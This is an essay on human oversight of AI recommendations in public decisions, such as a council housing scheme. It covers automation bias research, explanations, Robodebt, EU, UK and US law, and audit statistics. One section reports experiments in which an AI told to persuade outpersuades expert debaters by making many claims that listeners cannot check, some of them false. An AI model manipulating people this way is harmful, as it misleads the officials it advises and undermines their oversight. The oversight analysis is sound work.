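Most participants in the kidney allocation interviews wanted human supervision. Governments usually promise that the system will only make recommendations and an official will decide. This protects people only if the official notices when a recommendation is wrong, and in experiments reviewers often don't.

### Whether reviewers catch errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured it in 27 radiologists, who read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to about 46%.

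*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and both together. It measured differences in Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision.

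The outcome depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe one research team that used the same set-up for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. If the errors of person and AI were unrelated, at least one of them would be right on

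1 − 0.45 × 0.27 ≈ 88% of the hotel reviews and 1 − 0.19 × 0.27 ≈ 95% of the birds.

The people looking at birds got most of the available benefit. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

Reviewers can also do harm by overturning good advice. Suppose a system gives yes-or-no recommendations and is wrong in a share e of cases. A reviewer corrects a share c of its errors and wrongly overturns a share f of its correct recommendations. She reduces the number of errors only if

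e × c > (1 − e) × f.

Suppose the reviewer corrects 40% of the system's errors (c) and changes 3% of its correct answers to wrong ones (f). If the system gets 2,000 of 10,000 cases wrong, she corrects 800 and introduces 240 new errors, which reduces the total from 2,000 to 1,440. If it gets only 200 wrong, she corrects 80 and introduces 294, so the same effort raises the total from 200 to 414.

A council can estimate c and f by mixing deliberately flawed recommendations with sound ones, provided it withdraws the flawed ones before anyone acts on them. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) used this design with students, who judged eight AI suggestions about their own proposals, four sound and four flawed.

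These findings count against relying on a final human sign-off to make a doubtful system safe, but they don't imply that the council should remove the official. The experiments in the meta-analysis used tasks with right answers, and nearly all of them predate the wide use of language models. When councillors disagree about whether the worst-off tenants should come first, there is no agreed accuracy score by which the machine could be "better alone".

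### Advice that comes with reasons

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reviewers do better when they can see an AI system's reasons. In the experiment, 228 people screened 48 proposals for solving social problems. They included 72 experts and 156 community screeners, according to an earlier paper on the experiment, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024). Some reviewers worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

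Across 3,002 decisions, screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially recommendations to reject. More agreement can be good, since the AI may be right, and in the 2025 paper both groups with AI did better than the people working alone. But adding rationales to the recommendations made people comply more without improving their decisions. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports a less favourable result from newer work on the experiment. Bare recommendations improved decisions, but recommendations with rationales did not, and the latter led people to reject many more proposals that an expert panel would have kept. The panel's opinion is only a stand-in for whether a proposal would have succeeded. Still, a council should worry about this kind of mistake, because a family it wrongly turns away gets nothing and may never learn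 why.

A field experiment at Tapestry, the fashion company that owns Coach and Kate Spade, found a different problem. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) studied employees who decide how many of each product to send to each shop. Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* describes the two programs that advised them. Half of the decisions were informed by a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales, which anyone could follow, and the rest by a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays.

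The employees accepted the opaque model's advice more often and got better results with it. When the simple average gave a surprising recommendation, they made up a story about what had gone wrong and overruled it, which DeStefano and colleagues call overconfident troubleshooting. Even when the two programs performed about equally well, overruling the simple one led to more empty shelves and lower revenue. The study's 31 interviews with 14 employees suggest a second cause. The staff knew respected colleagues had helped develop and test the opaque model, so the experiment can't show that opacity alone made the difference.

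So reasons made people too deferential in one experiment and too confident in their own judgement in the other. *On Interpretability and Overreliance* also finds that people can rely too much on a model they are able to follow. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes research in which an AI predicted from 134,436 short biographies whether each person was a teacher or a professor. People were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule it when the explanation highlighted words such as "he" and "she" than when it highlighted words about the job, because they suspected bias. These decisions to overrule it were no more accurate than the others. Explanations seem to change how often people overrule a system more than they improve people's choice of when to do so, which fits the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that explanations made no significant difference on average.

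Some reviewers prefer not to know the reasons behind an AI's advice. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as lending officers for real $10,000 loan requests. They often chose not to see why the AI had rated one borrower as riskier than another, although the explanation could have revealed that race or gender played a part. They skipped it most often when their own bonuses depended on repayment. Hüholt and Szech's participants, who handed a moral choice to an AI more readily than to another person, may have had a similar motive. An official with a long queue and a painful decision also has reasons to avoid examining the AI's advice closely.

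### Persuasive advice

A language model can also argue back when a reviewer has doubts, and it can be more persuasive than expert human debaters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, the people being persuaded rated a policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an AI or a human. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a conversation on a neutral topic did. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After 43 of the debaters had eight hours of coaching with the AI that had out-persuaded them, they tried again, and AI still moved opinion 4.1 points more than they did.

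The debaters were as persuasive as the AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and human-length messages, about 50 words every minute and a half. Without these limits, it sent messages averaging 294 words almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation instead of 12. The number of claims predicted how persuasive each group was better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners could hardly tell when claims were false, since the share of a speaker's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the speaker had lied or made things up.

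In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by 21. Five to ten months later, the effects on opinion had mostly faded, and the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But an official could approve a list the same afternoon, before the effect has faded.

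The AI in these experiments had instructions to persuade, which a council's adviser presumably wouldn't have, and the listeners were survey participants rather than officials with files in front of them. But a reviewer who asks an adviser to defend its recommendation invites persuasion. A council could limit the length of the defence and require a source for every claim. The experiment changed speed and length together, so it doesn't show whether limiting speed or limiting length would have more effect.

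A long conversation may also leave the official feeling that she understands the case. In 2024 the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued in *Nature* that AI tools could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less, and described three illusions. In the illusion of explanatory depth, which Rozenblit and Keil found with zips and locks, a scientist mistakes what the tool can explain for what she can explain herself. In the illusion of exploratory breadth, she thinks she is considering every possible hypothesis, but considers only those the tool can test. In the illusion of objectivity, she forgets that the tool reflects the standpoints of its builders and its training data.

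A housing committee could suffer from all three. Its members may be unable to say why one estate ranks above another, may never discuss options that aren't in the database, and may treat the ranking as neutral. Messeri and Crockett were writing about scientists and did not test their argument, but experiments support part of it. In 2016 Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb found that people rated their own understanding of an invented natural phenomenon higher after hearing that scientists understood it, although they had learned nothing about how it worked. A councillor can easily test her own understanding by closing the screen and explaining the recommendation to a colleague.

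### Whether required review makes bad systems acceptable

In a 2022 article, Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, examined 41 policies from around the world that call for human oversight of such algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some require oversight to be "meaningful". Green argues from evidence of this kind that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He also thinks the policies do harm by making it easier to adopt a flawed system. An agency can answer any criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on a junior official instead of on those who bought the system.

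He would put the burden on institutions. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that the proposed form of human review works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case before it could go ahead.

Critics of this view can point to reviewers who did catch errors. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault caused a program to display some wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the program when its score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had heard the calls and could look up the family's records, so they knew things the score left out. The birdwatchers in the meta-analysis had a similar advantage. A reviewer with independent information is much more useful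 than one who sees only the machine's summary.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in a 2023 article on humans in the loop that correcting errors is only one of the jobs a human can have. A person may also be there to treat the applicant with dignity, justify the decision, slow the process down, or take responsibility. Someone who is about to lose her home may reasonably want a person to hear her, even if this doesn't make the decision more accurate.

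Both replies are right, but most of Green's case still holds. The hotline workers show that review can work under good conditions, so an agency should have to show that it has those conditions. If an agency employs a reviewer for the sake of dignity or delay, it shouldn't present her as protection against error.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to claim back welfare payments. The payments depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office held only yearly or part-yearly totals. The scheme spread those totals evenly across the fortnights they covered and compared the results with the income people had reported.

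Suppose a casual worker earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, $26,000 in total. For the other 13 fortnights she had no work, correctly reported no income and received benefits. The average over 26 fortnights is $1,000, so the program's figures suggest that she hid

13 × $1,000 = $13,000.

She then had to prove otherwise, often with payslips several years old. If she didn't reply or couldn't find them, the department could calculate a debt from the average.

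Officials had previously investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year themselves and could ask employers for missing details. By late 2016 the new scheme was sending about that many letters a week. By the time the government accepted that averaging alone couldn't establish a debt, it had raised more than A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against over 400,000 people.

Several kinds of oversight failed to stop Robodebt for years. Government lawyers warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that its method didn't fit the law. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that an income average didn't prove a debt. The department neither challenged these rulings in a higher court nor changed its method, and the tribunal didn't publish them, so other people in the same position couldn't use them. The scheme ended only after Deanna Amato sued in the Federal Court and the government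 conceded her case in November 2019. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

The program's arithmetic was correct, so having another official check it at the end of the process wouldn't have helped much. Somebody had to ask whether an average could show what a person earned in a particular fortnight, and have the power to stop the scheme if it couldn't. The case is little evidence about AI, because the program didn't learn from data and people inside the government knew about the flaw. A language model's flaws would usually be harder to find, but finding them would be just as useless if nobody were required to act on them.

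### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act classifies as high-risk the AI systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires authorities that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

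Article 27 requires public bodies, and some private ones, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The assessment must cover who will be affected, what harm could result, how people will oversee the system, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

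These rules would probably cover a system that ranks tenants for help. They probably wouldn't cover one that advises a council on whether to build a clinic or a library, because it doesn't assess anyone's eligibility, though its advice could affect far more people.

Data-protection law already applies. Since May 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws, generally with safeguards such as letting people contest the result and get a human to intervene. A system can still fall under the rule even if an official approves everything it recommends. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be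 an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

Britain loosened its version with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data-protection provisions took effect in February 2026. Organisations can now make most kinds of decision automatically if they tell the people affected, let them comment, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful" human involvement. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

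Memorandum M-25-21 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget has set the rules on AI for US federal agencies since April 2025. It gave them a year to bring "high-impact" AI up to minimum standards, which include testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, trained staff, human oversight and a way to appeal. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects, for example on access to government services. Agencies must stop a use that doesn't comply, unless they grant a waiver. The memorandum doesn't bind cities or states.

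These rules all call for a human who can intervene, but none sets a minimum share of errors that person must catch. A council could comply with all of them and still have the reviewer who raises the number of errors from 200 to 414.

### A check for each gap

The council with 100 places on its tenant scheme needs checks aimed at what the system may fail to understand. A reviewer can confirm a household's arrears, but she can't tell from one file whether the scheme prevents evictions.

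| What the system may fail to understand | Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Local circumstances | Someone who knows the area confirms the facts | The records are often wrong or out of date |
| What a place on the scheme achieves | The council draws lots among similar households and compares the results | Households with a place do no better |
| Which facts the answer should depend on | Testers change one fact at a time | The advice changes with the surname, or stays the same when arrears double |
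| How people will respond | The council starts small and compares applications before and after the rule becomes public | Many cases appear just past the threshold |
| What the division is for | Elected councillors set the aims and publish them | The advice changes when officials reword the question |
| Which option suits those aims | The system sets out several divisions and what each would do | Every option serves the same aim |
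| Why it gave its advice | Someone checks each reason against the original record | The record doesn't support the reason |
| Something nobody anticipated | People can appeal, and the council can reverse its decisions | Successful appeals share the same cause |

What-if tests are quick because testers don't have to wait to see how cases turn out. They could take 200 past cases, change only the surname, and count how often the advice changes. They should also submit each case twice unchanged. If the advice changes in 12 cases with a new surname and in 11 with the same one, the system is unstable, but there is little sign that names bias it. This kind of test would have exposed the British liver score's mistake about cancer. Testers have to decide beforehand which facts ought to matter, because the test can't show that.

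The case for giving reviewers several options instead of one rests partly on how they think. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) points out that explaining a recommendation doesn't help people assess the alternatives. Withholding the recommendation for a while makes them think about the decision, but the explanation they see is still about the machine's choice. The paper therefore proposes systems that offer evidence about each option. In an experiment in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people used the evidence more often when they had to weigh possible answers than when they received a recommendation. In some cases, though, many participants followed the evidence to a wrong decision.

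For the scheme, the system might show one list that prevents the most evictions, one that puts the tenants in greatest danger first, and one that splits the places, with the expected number of evictions under each. Councillors could then see that the second list is expected to lead to 15 more evictions than the first and decide whether they accept that. Whoever chooses the options still has a lot of power, so any councillor, and perhaps a tenants' association, should be able to add one and have officials work out its effects in the same way.

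An officer who checks the model's reasons against records does not have to rely on its explanation being faithful. If the model's stated reason is that a tenant owes three months' rent, the officer can look in the rent account. "High need" is harder to check, because somebody has to find out what the system counted as need. In the American health programme, they would have found that it was patients' bills. The officer should write down her own view of the case before she reads the model's advice, so that she can compare the two.

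Appeals miss some errors, because a family that wrongly gets a place has no reason to complain and a family that doesn't know a program considered it can't. The council therefore has to tell people who miss out that a program considered them, and give the facts the decision relied on. It could also keep 5 of the 100 places for families who win appeals, because winning is worth little when no places are left. After Robodebt, the most important rule is that a successful appeal should start a search for every other case with the same fault, and that someone outside the department should be able to suspend the system until the search is complete.

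Introducing the system in stages limits the damage from errors that the other checks miss. For three months, the system might make recommendations that nobody acts on while officials allocate places as before. It could then advise on 10 places, and on more only if it meets conditions that the council set in advance. The council can reverse a place on the scheme but not an eviction, so cases with a court date should stay with experienced staff longest. The council also has to keep enough people who can do the work without the system, or it won't realistically be able to turn the system off.

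A system that acts as well as advises needs closer supervision. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that putting a human in the loop isn't enough for AI agents. They distinguish auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it in real time, and steering it. If an agent looks up records, writes to landlords and then proposes a list, an official who sees only the list can't undo the disclosure of a tenant's debts in a letter already sent. She needs to approve the letters before they go out, or keep the agent from sending any.

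These checks take money and staff time, and a small council may not have enough of either. It may do better with a short published rule that residents can understand and challenge, even if a sophisticated system would choose slightly better on average.

### What an audit can prove

Suppose auditors draw n past recommendations at random, investigate each one thoroughly and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is

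(1 − p)ⁿ.

The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one for which this chance is 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 300 clean cases, p is about 1%. A system that makes 100 errors in every 10,000 decisions would therefore still pass this audit about one time in 20. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean cases. A single error among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

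The calculation assumes that the auditors recognise every error. If they would notice only 60% of them, which may be generous given the mammogram results, 300 apparently clean cases are compatible with an error rate of about

1% / 0.6 ≈ 1.7%,

or some 166 errors in 10,000. Auditors who read the system's explanation first will probably notice fewer.

An audit, like a track record, is weak evidence about unusual cases. If 5% of applicants are people leaving hospital or prison, a random sample of 300 will include about 15 of them, and finding no errors among those 15 leaves open an error rate of up to 18% for that group. Auditors should therefore take a separate sample from each group they are worried about. To get the 1% limit for people leaving hospital, they would need 300 such cases, and a small town may not have that many in ten years.

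The auditors need a new sample if the developer replaces the model, or if a factory closes and a different kind of tenant starts to apply. They also need a standard for what counts as an error. An audit of Robodebt that checked whether the program had averaged people's incomes correctly could have examined 3,000 cases and found nothing wrong.
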